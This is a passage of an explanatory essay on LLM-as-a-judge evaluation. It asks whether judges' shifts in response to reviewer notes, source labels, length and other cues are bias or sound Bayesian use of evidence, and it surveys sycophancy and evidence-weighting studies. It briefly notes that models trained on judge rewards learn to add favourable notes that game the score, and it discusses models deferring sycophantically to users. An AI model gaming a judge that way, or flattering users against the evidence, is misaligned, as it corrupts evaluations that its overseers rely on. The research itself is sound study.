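# Bias or reasonable response to evidence? Interpreting the systematic preferences of language-model judges

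## How language models judge answers, and how their preferences are measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses answers, usually ones written by other language models. It reads an instruction and the text to be assessed, then returns a score or picks the better of two answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice more broadly, as evaluating objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. The instruction sets the criterion, such as correctness or overall quality.

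Language-model judges have systematic preferences. Their verdicts shift with an answer's length, its position in the prompt, or a short note about what earlier reviewers thought of it. Researchers usually call these shifts biases, but that name may not always be right, because some of these features carry information about how good an answer is.

LLM judges address weaknesses in two older methods of evaluation. Human experts can assess long, open-ended answers, but they are expensive and often disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a machine's text shares with a reference text. These metrics are cheap and repeatable, but they work badly for a story or a set of instructions, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. A language model can apply a plain-language criterion to either kind of text, and can judge more texts than any panel of experts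 could.

### Where judges are in use

The most familiar use of language-model judges is in benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. A short script can mark a multiple-choice answer, but an essay or a piece of advice has to be read, now often by another model. A model's ranking therefore depends partly on the judge's preferences.

Judges also supply rewards in training, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Justice or Prejudice?*. The model in training produces answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns to produce whatever the judge prefers, for good reasons or bad ones. Data selection is a simpler way to get the same effect. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *The Format is the Filter*. A practitioner has a judge score every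 candidate example, then trains a model on the top-scoring fraction.

Developers also use judges for safety testing and monitoring. Anthropic released Petri, a set of open-source tests in which one model plays out a scenario with the model under test and a judge model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour such as deception. The company has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge applies the same rubric to every transcript. Other judges work while a system is running, such as the one in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which scores each step as it happens and acts as a gate.

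### Scoring one answer, or choosing between two

In the scoring format, also called pointwise, the judge sees a single answer and grades it. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and explain its reasoning before giving the number. Other scales run from 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and the coarsest offers only "accept" and "reject".

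In the pairwise format, the judge receives two answers to the same question, with labels such as A and B, and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues distinguish versions by how many options the judge has. With two options, the judge must choose a winner even if it finds no difference. A third option allows a tie, and a fourth splits ties into "both good" and "both bad".

Each format has a weakness that matters for the study of bias. A judge that scores a single answer has nothing to compare it with, and Ye and colleagues warn that the context can easily sway the score when there is no reference answer. Some prompts therefore include one, which helps most with facts the judge may not know. Comparing answers gives the judge a point of reference, but one answer has to come first, and the order may influence the judgment.

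Separate scores can also be converted into comparisons, with the higher score winning and equal scores making a tie. Converting comparisons into scores takes more work. In one of the designs that Gondara and colleagues tested, the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt and gives each comparison a verdict $v$ from +2, a strong win for answer A, to −2, a strong win for answer B. The formula $1/(1+e^{-v})$ turns the verdict into a win probability for A, which is 0.88 for a strong win and 0.5 for a tie. An answer's score is its average win probability over its comparisons, so an answer with one strong win and one tie gets 0.69. If the judge tends to favor the answer in slot A, that tendency also affects these scores unless the experimenter balances the order.

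Formats also differ in how specifically they state the criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders them from least to most specific. A holistic instruction requires one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately, and an atomic rubric breaks the task into yes-or-no items. "Does the response name the correct option?" leaves a judge much less room for interpretation than "How good is this response?", and the conclusions in some of the cases below depend on this difference.

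### The altered-pair experiment

Most evidence about judges' preferences comes from changing one feature of an answer and comparing the judge's verdicts on the two versions. The changed feature is called a cue, a term that covers anything in the judge's input that might affect its verdict.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. The question describes a man who lay on soft moss and looked up at the trees, and asks where he was. The options are (A) Niagara Falls, (B) forest, (C) waterfall, (D) ground and (E) tree. The language model GPT-4o-mini correctly answered (B), explaining that moss and trees typically occur in a forest.

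Xu and colleagues made the altered version by appending a note to this answer: "19% of previous reviewers rated this response as high-quality." The note came from a template, and there were no actual reviewers. They did not change the answer itself.

The judge then scores each version in a separate run, without seeing the other. The study's default prompt describes the model as a very strict judge, sets a rating scale of 1 to 10, and includes the line "only truly exceptional answers deserve a score of 7 or higher". The prompt is strict because a lenient judge gives most answers a high score, which leaves little room for a favourable cue to raise it. The judge must output only a single integer. It generates this output greedily, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), which removes most of the chance variation between runs.

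This prompt asks the judge to rate "the response" without giving any criteria. The template as printed has a slot for the answer but none for the question, although the judge receives both in the formal description of the method.

The score shift is the score of the altered answer minus the score of the original. If the plain moss answer got a 6 and the version with the note got a 4 (invented figures), the shift would be −2. A single pair tells little, since scores are whole numbers and one answer may have quirks of its own. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine benchmarks, and averaged the shifts:

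$$\text{mean score shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s(\text{altered}_i) - s(\text{original}_i)\bigr)$$

With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, unfavourable reviewer notes lowered the mean score from 5.84 to 4.28, a shift of −1.56. This is an average over all the questions, not the result for the moss answer. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, far behind the judges a leading laboratory would use today, so the number is here only to illustrate the method.

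The design is strong because each answer serves as its own control. Correctness, style and difficulty are the same in both versions, so something about the added note caused the drop.

The pairwise variant works similarly. Ye and colleagues write the judge's input as an instruction $I$, a question $Q$ and two responses $R_1$ and $R_2$. They replace $R_2$ with an altered version $g(R_2)$, run the judge again and check whether its choice changes. In one of their examples, two assistants correctly compute the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1) as 11, and the alteration adds an invented book citation to the second assistant's answer. Because the verdict is a choice rather than a score, the usual summary is the share of pairs in which the choice stays the same.

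### The main cues

Reviewer notes are one kind of marker, a short text that an experimenter adds to an answer to give information about it. A marker may attribute the answer to GPT-4 or to the much weaker GPT-2, or describe it as carefully revised. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adds markers for the author's supposed age, gender, race and educational status, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests whether a false note can still sway a judge that can use tools to check the work.

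Length is harder to isolate, because extra words may be padding or may add an explanation the reader needs. Experimenters try to hold the content fixed by having another model lengthen an answer with transitional phrases. Early papers treated a preference for long answers as a standard defect of LLM judges. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 comparison of 21 judges, recommends that judge validation stop emphasizing length, at least for ordinary pairwise prompts.

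In pairwise comparisons, the order of the answers can affect the judge's choice. The swap test measures this effect by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the first answer both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, so the order influenced at least one of those choices.

The last of the main cues is whether the judge wrote the answer. An experimenter can change the name on an answer but cannot vary true authorship on its own, because an answer that the judge really wrote also differs from its rivals in wording and content, and possibly in quality. If the judge prefers its own answer, the preference alone does not show whether the judge is favouring itself or judging correctly.

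### What the experiment leaves out

Even if the reviewer note reliably lowers the score, the judge is not necessarily biased. Bias means responding systematically to a cue in a way that the criterion and the cue's value as evidence do not warrant, and the difference between two scores does not show whether the response is warranted.

Suppose the experimenter instead replaces "forest" with "tree" and (B) with (E) in the moss answer. The procedure is the same as for the reviewer note: score both versions, subtract, and average over many questions. The score should fall, and nobody would call the fall a bias. A judge whose score did not change would be faulty. The two experiments could even produce the same number. They differ in a premise that comes from outside the data, namely that the wrong option bears on the quality of the answer and the note does not.

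Studies of judge bias tend to define bias in a way that assumes the altered feature is irrelevant to the verdict. Ye and colleagues require that an alteration leave the response's correctness intact and preserve its meaning as far as possible, then treat any difference between the verdicts on the original and altered versions as a sign of bias. Xu and colleagues define scoring bias as a systematic difference between inputs that differ only in "semantics-irrelevant surface attributes". Under these definitions, a changed verdict does imply a biased judge, but only because the alteration is already assumed to be irrelevant. *The Judge Who Never Admits* uses a somewhat looser standard, under which a faithful judge may shift its verdict if it openly names the cue as the reason. This standard tests candour, so a judge could meet it while giving the cue far too much weight. *A Judge Should Know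 What Changed* (2026) objects that mechanistic studies of judge bias, which look inside the model, test only edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, and so don't show whether the judge responds to edits that should change it.

The premise is doubtful for the reviewer note. If the 19% were a true figure from competent reviewers, bad answers would get such a note more often than good ones, and a reader who could not assess the answer directly would be right to lower their estimate of its quality. Xu and colleagues grant that the drop in score might be "a rational evidence-integration response", and they look for a way to rule this out.

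The moss question is a strong case for calling the drop a bias, because anyone who sees the five options can tell that "forest" is right, and the opinion of earlier reviewers then adds very little. But the same study also draws questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, where a small judge may have no idea whether the answer is correct and a tally of reviewers could be its best evidence. The same note could therefore be nearly worthless in one prompt and informative in another, so the formal standards for calling a change of verdict an error have to account for what the judge can work out for itself.

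People usually defend the premise with human ratings. If raters compare the original with the altered answer and find them equally good, the argument goes, the judge should not have scored them differently. Ye and colleagues built their automated method partly to avoid human ratings, which are expensive and subjective. Xu and colleagues had graduate students rate pairs of answers on a five-point scale, with 3 for "equivalent". What such ratings can show depends on what the raters knew and how they understood their task. A rater who has checked that the man is in a forest can safely ignore the note, but a judge that is unsure of the answer may not be able to.

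## When a change of verdict is an error, and when a cue is evidence

The most common standard for assessing a change of verdict is invariance, which requires the verdict to stay the same when nothing relevant to it has changed. Under this standard, a judge that lowers its score after reading a reviewer note has made a mistake. Under an alternative standard based on Bayes' rule, the verdict should move as far as the new information justifies, so the same judge may have reasoned well. Both standards require the verdict to stay the same when the cue is uninformative. They differ when the cue is informative and the judge is unsure of its verdict.

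### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Let $s(x)$ be the judge's score for an answer $x$, and let $T$ be a change that preserves the answer's content, such as new formatting. Invariance requires

$$E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],$$

where $E$ is the average over answers and over any randomness in the judge's output. Because this compares averages, a judge that raised half its scores by two points and lowered the other half by two would pass. A stricter version requires the same verdict for each answer separately. Tapwal (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applies the idea to judges of summaries and dialogue. A judge is "cue-invariant" if its rankings and explanations stay stable when non-evidential cues change and the texts do not.

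Whether a change of verdict is an error depends largely on whether the cue is non-evidential. *The Judge Who Never Admits* describes all its added labels as semantically irrelevant, yet one of them credits the answer to an expert, to test whether judges "defer excessively" to authority. Calling some deference excessive implies that a smaller amount is acceptable, but a requirement of invariance treats any deference to the label as an error.

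Even where zero is right, invariance covers only half of what a judge has to do. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly invariant. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore sorts edits by their effect on the correct verdict and measures two probabilities, writing $J(x)$ for the judge's verdict:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged,}$$

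$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that change the correct verdict.}$$

$S$ is invariance and $R$ is construct sensitivity, where the construct is the property the judge is supposed to assess. The judge that always answers 7 has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit, however trivial, has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. The average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 for both judges, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

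Neither number limits the other. The two kinds of edit form separate sets of inputs, so one can construct a judge that keeps its verdict with any chosen probability on one set and changes it with any chosen probability on the other. In a single real judge, however, the two numbers usually trade off, because a coarse scale such as "accept" or "reject" hides small responses to both kinds of edit. The researchers therefore had each judge give a graded score, converted the scores into verdicts at a threshold they chose, and compared judges only at thresholds where $S$ was at least 0.90.

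In their experiment, the judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If the evidence supports "the method may improve performance in this basin", then changing "this basin" to "all basins" or "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" should change the verdict. New formatting, a more formal register or a different order of clauses should not change it. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and the judges came from other families. Three human annotators decided whether each edit made the claim go too far.

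Averaged over seven judges and four domains, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The judges kept their verdict after about 19 in 20 harmless edits, but also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached $R = 0.561$, while Llama 4 Scout reached only 0.093. The judges caught strengthened quantifiers 44.5% of the time and deleted hedges 21.0% of the time. Most of them are small or cheap models, so a leading model might well do better. Some of the misses may also come from the threshold, since a judge's score can move in response to a change without crossing it. Even so, the gap is too large for a high invariance score to show that a judge reads carefully.

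Whether an edit preserves the correct verdict depends on the criterion. Rewriting a chatty answer in formal language doesn't matter if the judge is assessing whether the claims fit the evidence, but it does if the judge is assessing tone. The size of an edit also doesn't show whether the correct verdict has changed, because replacing "some" with "all" changes a claim, while thoroughly rewriting a paragraph may leave its claims unchanged.

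Experimenters can misclassify edits. In the same study, the edits that padded a sentence were supposed to be harmless. But the model that wrote them used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence never established. For 31 of the first 46 edits, a majority of annotators said the edit changed how far the claim went. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, one annotator still counted 32 of 46 edits as changes, while the other two counted almost none. The researchers excluded the padding edits from the results.

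Suppose, though, that the sorting is settled and the criterion is correctness. A reviewer note doesn't change the correct verdict on the moss answer, so any change in the judge's verdict is an error by the definition of $S$. But if the judge is unsure of the answer, the note can change the best verdict for it to give, and a requirement of invariance doesn't allow for this.

### What Bayes' rule requires of a judge

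Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. If three answers in four are right, the odds that a given answer is right are 3 to 1, and the rule is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The prior odds are the judge's odds that the answer is right before it takes the note into account, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the note accompanies right answers than wrong ones. A ratio below 1 counts against the answer.

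A note reporting bad reviews might appear on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The likelihood ratio for the answer being right is then 0.2/0.6, or one third. A judge that starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the answer is right should therefore move to 1 to 1, lowering its probability from 75% to 50%. For example, if 300 of 400 answers are right, the note appears on 60 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so half the answers with the note are right. A judge that gave the same verdict with or without the note would be invariant, but it would be ignoring useful evidence.

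In this example, the absence of a note is also evidence. Of the 280 answers without one, 240 are right and 40 are wrong, or 6 to 1, so a judge with information about the reviews should become more confident that an answer is right when it has no note. An altered-pair experiment treats the version without a note as neutral, which is fair only if the judge has no reason to expect a note.

If someone attaches the notes without regard to quality, the notes appear equally often on right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

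The prior matters just as much. Suppose the judge has checked the answer itself and puts the odds that it is right at 99 to 1. The same bad-review note lowers the odds to 33 to 1, a fall in probability from 99% to 97%. Suppose also that the judge's score rises in a straight line from 1, when it is sure the answer is wrong, to 10, when it is sure the answer is right. The note should then lower the score by 2.25 points at prior odds of 3 to 1 and by 0.17 points at 99 to 1. The drop of 1.56 that Xu and colleagues measured with one small judge would be too small in the first case and about nine times too large in the second. No real judge converts its beliefs into scores so neatly, but we still can't call any score shift excessive without knowing how sure the judge was beforehand and how strong the note was as evidence.

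When a judge has already read the answer, the 20% and 60% should describe answers that look the same to the judge as this one, because the note should count only for the information it adds. If the reviewers marked an answer down for sloppy reasoning that the judge has also noticed, adjusting for the note would count the sloppiness twice. A wrong answer that passes the judge's check may also be the kind that fooled the reviewers, in which case the note is weak evidence either way. So for a judge that can check the answer, even lowering the odds to 33 to 1 may be too large an adjustment.

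Language models tend to give their own prior too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recorded how probable a model found each possible answer to a problem, then showed it an answer from a tool or a user and measured how its choice shifted. Bayes' rule gives the log prior odds a weight of exactly 1 in the final log odds. In the nine models they tested on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a judge had a weight of 0.4, its prior odds of 99 to 1 would count as only about 6 to 1, and the bad-review note would lower them to about 2 to 1, a probability of 68% instead of the 97% that Bayes' rule gives. This is an extrapolation, because the models in that study were solving problems, not judging answers.

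A model that can check an answer correctly may not act on that check. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted 93 to 100% of the suggested answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. The same evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones. A Bayesian who knows how reliable a source is cannot expect to lose accuracy by listening to it, since they can always give it no weight. The harm to the stronger models is therefore a sign that they weighted the evidence badly. In practice, the strongest judges may still follow a reviewer's opinion, even though they need it least.

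### Three questions inside "is it rational?"

Asking whether a judge's response to a cue is rational runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the cue is informative in the population, meaning across the answers the judge evaluates. The notes that Xu and colleagues invented were not informative, but notes from real reviewers in a working system might be. This question matters most to anyone who uses the scores, because responding to an uninformative cue makes a ranking worse, even if the response was reasonable given the information the judge had.

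Another question is whether the judge had reason to think the cue informative. The judge sees only one prompt, not the population of prompts. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that we should assess a change of answer *ex ante*, by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. Good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. On this view, a judge can believe a forged note without reasoning badly, but only if the note looks credible. If an answer ends with a tally from unidentified reviewers, the answer's author could have written the tally. Kawada and Kellis show that if two sources could both have produced the same text, no reader can tell from the text alone which one did.

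Whether a change of verdict is an error also depends on whether the judge's instructions allowed the cue to count. Journals that review papers blind withhold the author's name even though it may well predict quality, and there are good reasons to give a judge a similar rule. For the race and gender labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the obvious reason is fairness. A developer could reasonably forbid the judge to use such a label even if it correlated with quality in some set of answers.

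A developer who plans to average the judge's score with the reviewers' ratings also has a statistical reason to want an independent opinion. If the judge has already adjusted its score to reflect the ratings, the average counts them twice. Incentives are another reason, perhaps the strongest when the judge supplies rewards for training. If favourable notes raise scores, the model in training will learn to write them, and they will soon appear on bad answers as often as on good ones.

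Xu and colleagues prompted the judge to rate "the response" and did not mention notes. This could mean that the judge should ignore everything except the response, or that it may use anything it is shown. The first reading seems more natural, because a person who asks for an assessment usually wants the assessor's own judgment. But it isn't clearly the right one, and one more sentence in the prompt would have removed the doubt.

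A judge that trusts a plausible but invented note has a reasonable belief and still produces a distorted score. Whether it reasoned badly is therefore a separate question from whether its scores mislead the people who use them. The first depends on what the judge had reason to think and was free to consider, and the second depends on how much evidence the cue actually provided.

### Measuring how much is too much

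A researcher can't say that a judge overreacted without knowing how much it should have changed its view. The cleanest way to establish this is to tell the model how reliable the evidence is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this method with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. Gemma first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it another language model's answer and stated how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. With two options, an adviser that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match its actual accuracy.

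When the model could not see its earlier answer, advice against that answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Advice in favour changed it 1.095 times as much, which is close to correct. Even when the disagreeing source had 50% accuracy, which made its advice worthless, the model usually switched unless it had started out at least 77% confident. The adviser was fictional, so its advice carried no information in the population, but the prompt had given the model a reason to use the advice and a definite weight to give it. The model's error was therefore in how much it changed its confidence, almost entirely when the advice disagreed with its answer. If judges share this tendency, they will overreact to unfavourable notes more than to favourable ones.

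Most cues don't come with a stated accuracy. Where none is given, the model can be asked for its own likelihoods, as Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) do in *BASIL*. They study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily with the user, and ask how much of a change in belief is sycophantic and how much is a sensible response to evidence. The model estimates the probability of an outcome $X$, then the probability of some evidence $E$ if $X$ is true and if it is false. These estimates determine the posterior the model should hold. For example, if it puts $X$ at 50%, and $E$ at 80% if $X$ is true and 40% if it is not, it should arrive at 67%. If it states 85% instead, it has updated too far by its own estimates.

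Atwell and colleagues measured the model's posterior under three conditions. In the "abstract" condition, the prompt contained only the evidence. In the third-party condition, it added that a named person believes $X$ will happen, and in the user condition, that the user believes it. They used three kinds of task with no certain answer: forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a given country.

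Changing the source of an opinion from a third party to the user is meant to isolate sycophancy, and it distinguishes models that otherwise look alike. Adding a third party's opinion and then attributing it to the user raised the log odds by a total of 0.398 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.551 for Llama 3.2 3B (a rise of 0.69 doubles the odds). For GPT-4o-mini, 0.323 of the rise came with the third party's opinion and only 0.075 with the change to the user's. The Llama model moved 0.079 away from the third party's opinion, then 0.624 towards the user's. GPT-4o-mini was therefore responding mostly to the fact that somebody held the opinion, while the Llama model was responding mostly to whose opinion it was. Testing only the user's opinion would not have revealed this difference.

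Another measure is the difference between the model's stated posterior and the calculated one. When a model had already updated too far, the user's opinion generally increased this error, for instance by 0.213 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.032 for Claude Haiku 4.5, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. When it had not updated far enough, the opinion reduced the error. These effects partly cancel, and GPT-4o-mini's overall change was just −0.012. A judge may therefore be responding to a cue even if its average error doesn't change.

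This measure of error calculates the posterior from the evidence $E$ but not the user's opinion, so it assumes the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the opinion is informative, that posterior is the wrong target. The third-party comparison is better on this point, though a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger with a common first name. The measure also tests only consistency, and a model can be consistent with its own likelihoods even when they are absurd. The models weren't very consistent even without an opinion. Before they were given one, their typical error was between 0.197 and 0.454 when the researchers asked directly for a probability, much more than the opinions usually added.

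Shapira and colleagues tested much stronger models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6). They took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option, attributed to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed the user more often than an ordinary third party, but followed credible sources much more often than the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Telling a model that the user would never see the answer made little difference. These results look more like weighing evidence, perhaps badly, than like flattery.

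It also means that a model can score well on sycophancy by rarely adopting suggestions from any source. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against Sonnet 5's 98%. Prompts and other interventions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two small open ones).

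The researchers then looked for a common mechanism. In the two small models, they set 1,000 weights to zero, chosen using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities barely changed. This is another form of the problem with the judge that always answers 7. Training a judge to ignore reviewer notes may also make it less responsive to things it should notice, and this would look like an improvement on a test that contains only irrelevant notes.

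Shapira and colleagues also state the main objection to using Bayes' rule as a standard. It gives a definite answer only if one knows the model's initial confidence and how informative the source is, and in ordinary language one usually knows neither. The questions in their own experiment come from MMLU-Pro, where most have ten options. With ten options, even a source that is right only 20% of the time can provide useful evidence. If its errors fall evenly on the other nine options, its endorsement of an option multiplies the odds of that option against any other by 2.25. If its errors cluster on the most tempting wrong option, an endorsement of that option is worth much less. So even a stated accuracy does not determine the likelihood ratio, and a judge can infer far less from a note that "19% of previous reviewers" liked an answer.

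I think the objection rules out precise verdicts in most real cases, but not all verdicts.

We can solve the equation for the ratio implied by a judge's change in odds. A judge that goes from odds of 99 to 1 that an answer is right to even odds has treated the note as 99 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, and hardly any panel of reviewers is that reliable. Whatever the ratio, a judge should not change its probability at all for a source known to be random, should change it more for a better source, and should change it less when it has already verified the answer.

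### Recognising a cue and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tests one of these requirements directly, using 500 scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is or which version of a document is current. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the source backing state A has the better track record, and in the other the records are swapped. In separate requests, the model has to identify which source has been more reliable and which state it supports. The swap effect is the share of choices for B when B's source has the better record, minus the share of choices for B when A's source does.

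Nearly all the larger models could identify the more reliable source. In these results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, how they used that knowledge varied across the full possible range.

| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Swap effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
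| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

If nothing else in a scenario favours either side, a Bayesian always backs the source with the better record, so 100 points is the right result and 0 is a failure to use known evidence. But a forced choice shows only which side a model prefers, not how strongly, so a model that slightly favours the better source and a model that trusts it blindly both score 100. The benchmark can therefore show that a model gives a cue too little weight, but is much less able to show that it gives a cue too much.

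The models also differed in which evidence they used. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to track records, but its choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from independent observations or repeated a single one. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 0.7 points in the same comparison. Some models responded strongly to the order of presentation, which provides no evidence. When a trusted record settled the disputed fact, most of the models in the table were right at least 97% of the time, so a test with clear answers would have shown almost none of this variation.

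Zhang and colleagues also used instructions to change how models weighed evidence. Adding a principle for weighing evidence to an organised record of the same facts raised the swap effect by 39.2 points in one Qwen model and 47.2 in another. If one added principle can change a model's use of a cue this much, a study that doesn't tell the judge what status a reviewer note has is partly measuring what the judge assumes about it.

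### Counting the correct verdicts that a cue overturns

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, avoid likelihood ratios altogether and look at outcomes. They begin by separating bias from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a mistake about the answer, and no irrelevant feature need be involved. To keep such mistakes out of the count, their bias sensitivity rate considers only pairs of answers that the judge ranked correctly before the cue was there:

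$$\text{bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before the cue and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts correct before the cue}}$$

The benchmark treats the preference of human annotators as the correct verdict. This standard is imperfect, because surface features alone can partly predict such preferences. The benchmark covers twelve kinds of cue, including length, confident tone, position and a claimed majority opinion. The cue usually favours the worse answer. Among the eleven judges that give their verdicts in words, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging. None of these judges is a current leading model.

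The bias sensitivity rate is easy to interpret when the cue is irrelevant, and it improves on counting every changed verdict. But a judge that is merely unstable will also lose some correct verdicts when the prompt changes, and the formula leaves out the wrong verdicts that become correct, which Zhou and colleagues report separately. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts went from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct, out of 4,504 pairs, a net loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figures were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of more than 21 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias sensitivity rate is about three and a half times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (35.2% against 10.2%), but its net loss is about ten times as large. Much of Claude's 10.2% may be instability, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was clearly following the cues.

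Cues that might be evidence cause a deeper problem. In the majority-opinion test, the prompt states that 90% of people prefer one of the answers, and it always names the worse one. Without this claim in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human annotators on 74.0% of the pairs, which is close to the 3 to 1 odds in the worked example. A judge in that position, with no reason to doubt the claim, should often change its verdict. The rate counts each such change from a correct verdict as bias because the new verdict is wrong. Shapira and colleagues reject this kind of assessment by outcome.

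Within the benchmark, moreover, the claimed majority is informative, because it always favours the worse answer. A judge that learned this pattern could get every pair right by voting against the majority. Zhou and colleagues also train judges on pairs in which the rejected answer carries the cue. This could teach a judge to penalise the cue instead of ignoring it, and a test built the same way would not reveal the difference.

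## Experiments with reviewer notes, sources and other markers

The moss example comes from an experiment with seven kinds of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Xu and colleagues collected answers to their 4,500 questions from six language models, altered each answer in all fourteen ways, and had seven judges score the results. The mean score shifts for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

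| Cue | Favourable version | Shift | Unfavourable version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer note | Most reviewers liked the answer (e.g. 96%) | −0.46 | Few did (e.g. 19%) | −1.56 |
| Author identity | An author from a well-regarded group | −0.19 | A "known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Citations | An invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags | −0.79 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
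| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | "Raw AI output", unreviewed | −0.57 |
| Source model | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

Four of the cues (reviewer notes, author identity, revision and source model) add a short text before or after the answer without changing its wording. The citation cue inserts references or tags but keeps the existing prose. Another language model rewrote the answer to vary its length or tone, so part of the shifts for those two cues could reflect real changes in quality.

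### When praise lowers the score

A favourable reviewer note lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.46 points on average, with a drop on all nine benchmarks. If the model had simply treated the notes as accurate, its scores would have risen.

The judge responded to what the notes reported. The mean score was 1.10 points higher when the note reported happy reviewers than when it reported unhappy ones. But both versions scored lower than the plain answer, perhaps because a reviewer note looks out of place.

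A sensible judge might mark an answer down for a glowing note, since the answer's author may have invented the praise. An unfavourable note is more believable, since few authors would invent bad reviews of their own work. A judge that suspected authors of writing the notes themselves could therefore reasonably react more strongly to bad reviews than to good ones.

The revision note doesn't fit this account. A judge that discounts self-praise should have discounted this note first, because its claim that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined" isn't attributed even to an invented reviewer. Instead, the note raised the score by 0.77 points, more than any other cue.

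Some of the unfavourable markers added little to what the judge could already see or assume. The "citation needed" tags came with a closing note that no cited source supports the claims, but the plain moss answer visibly cites nothing. The description "raw AI output" was also true of the plain answers, because language models wrote all of them. Adding it gave the judge some reason to lower the score if it had assumed a person wrote the plain answer, but almost none if it had already assumed a machine did, as is usually the case for answers LLM judges grade.

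The source label is more informative in general, because GPT-4 answers far more questions correctly than GPT-2. It also makes sense that the label "GPT-2" changed the score more than "GPT-4" did. A judge reading a competent answer probably already assumes a competent author, so only the "GPT-2" label adds much information. But GPT-2 could hardly have written most of these answers, so a judge that knows both models should doubt the "GPT-2" label.

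### Differences between benchmarks and between judges

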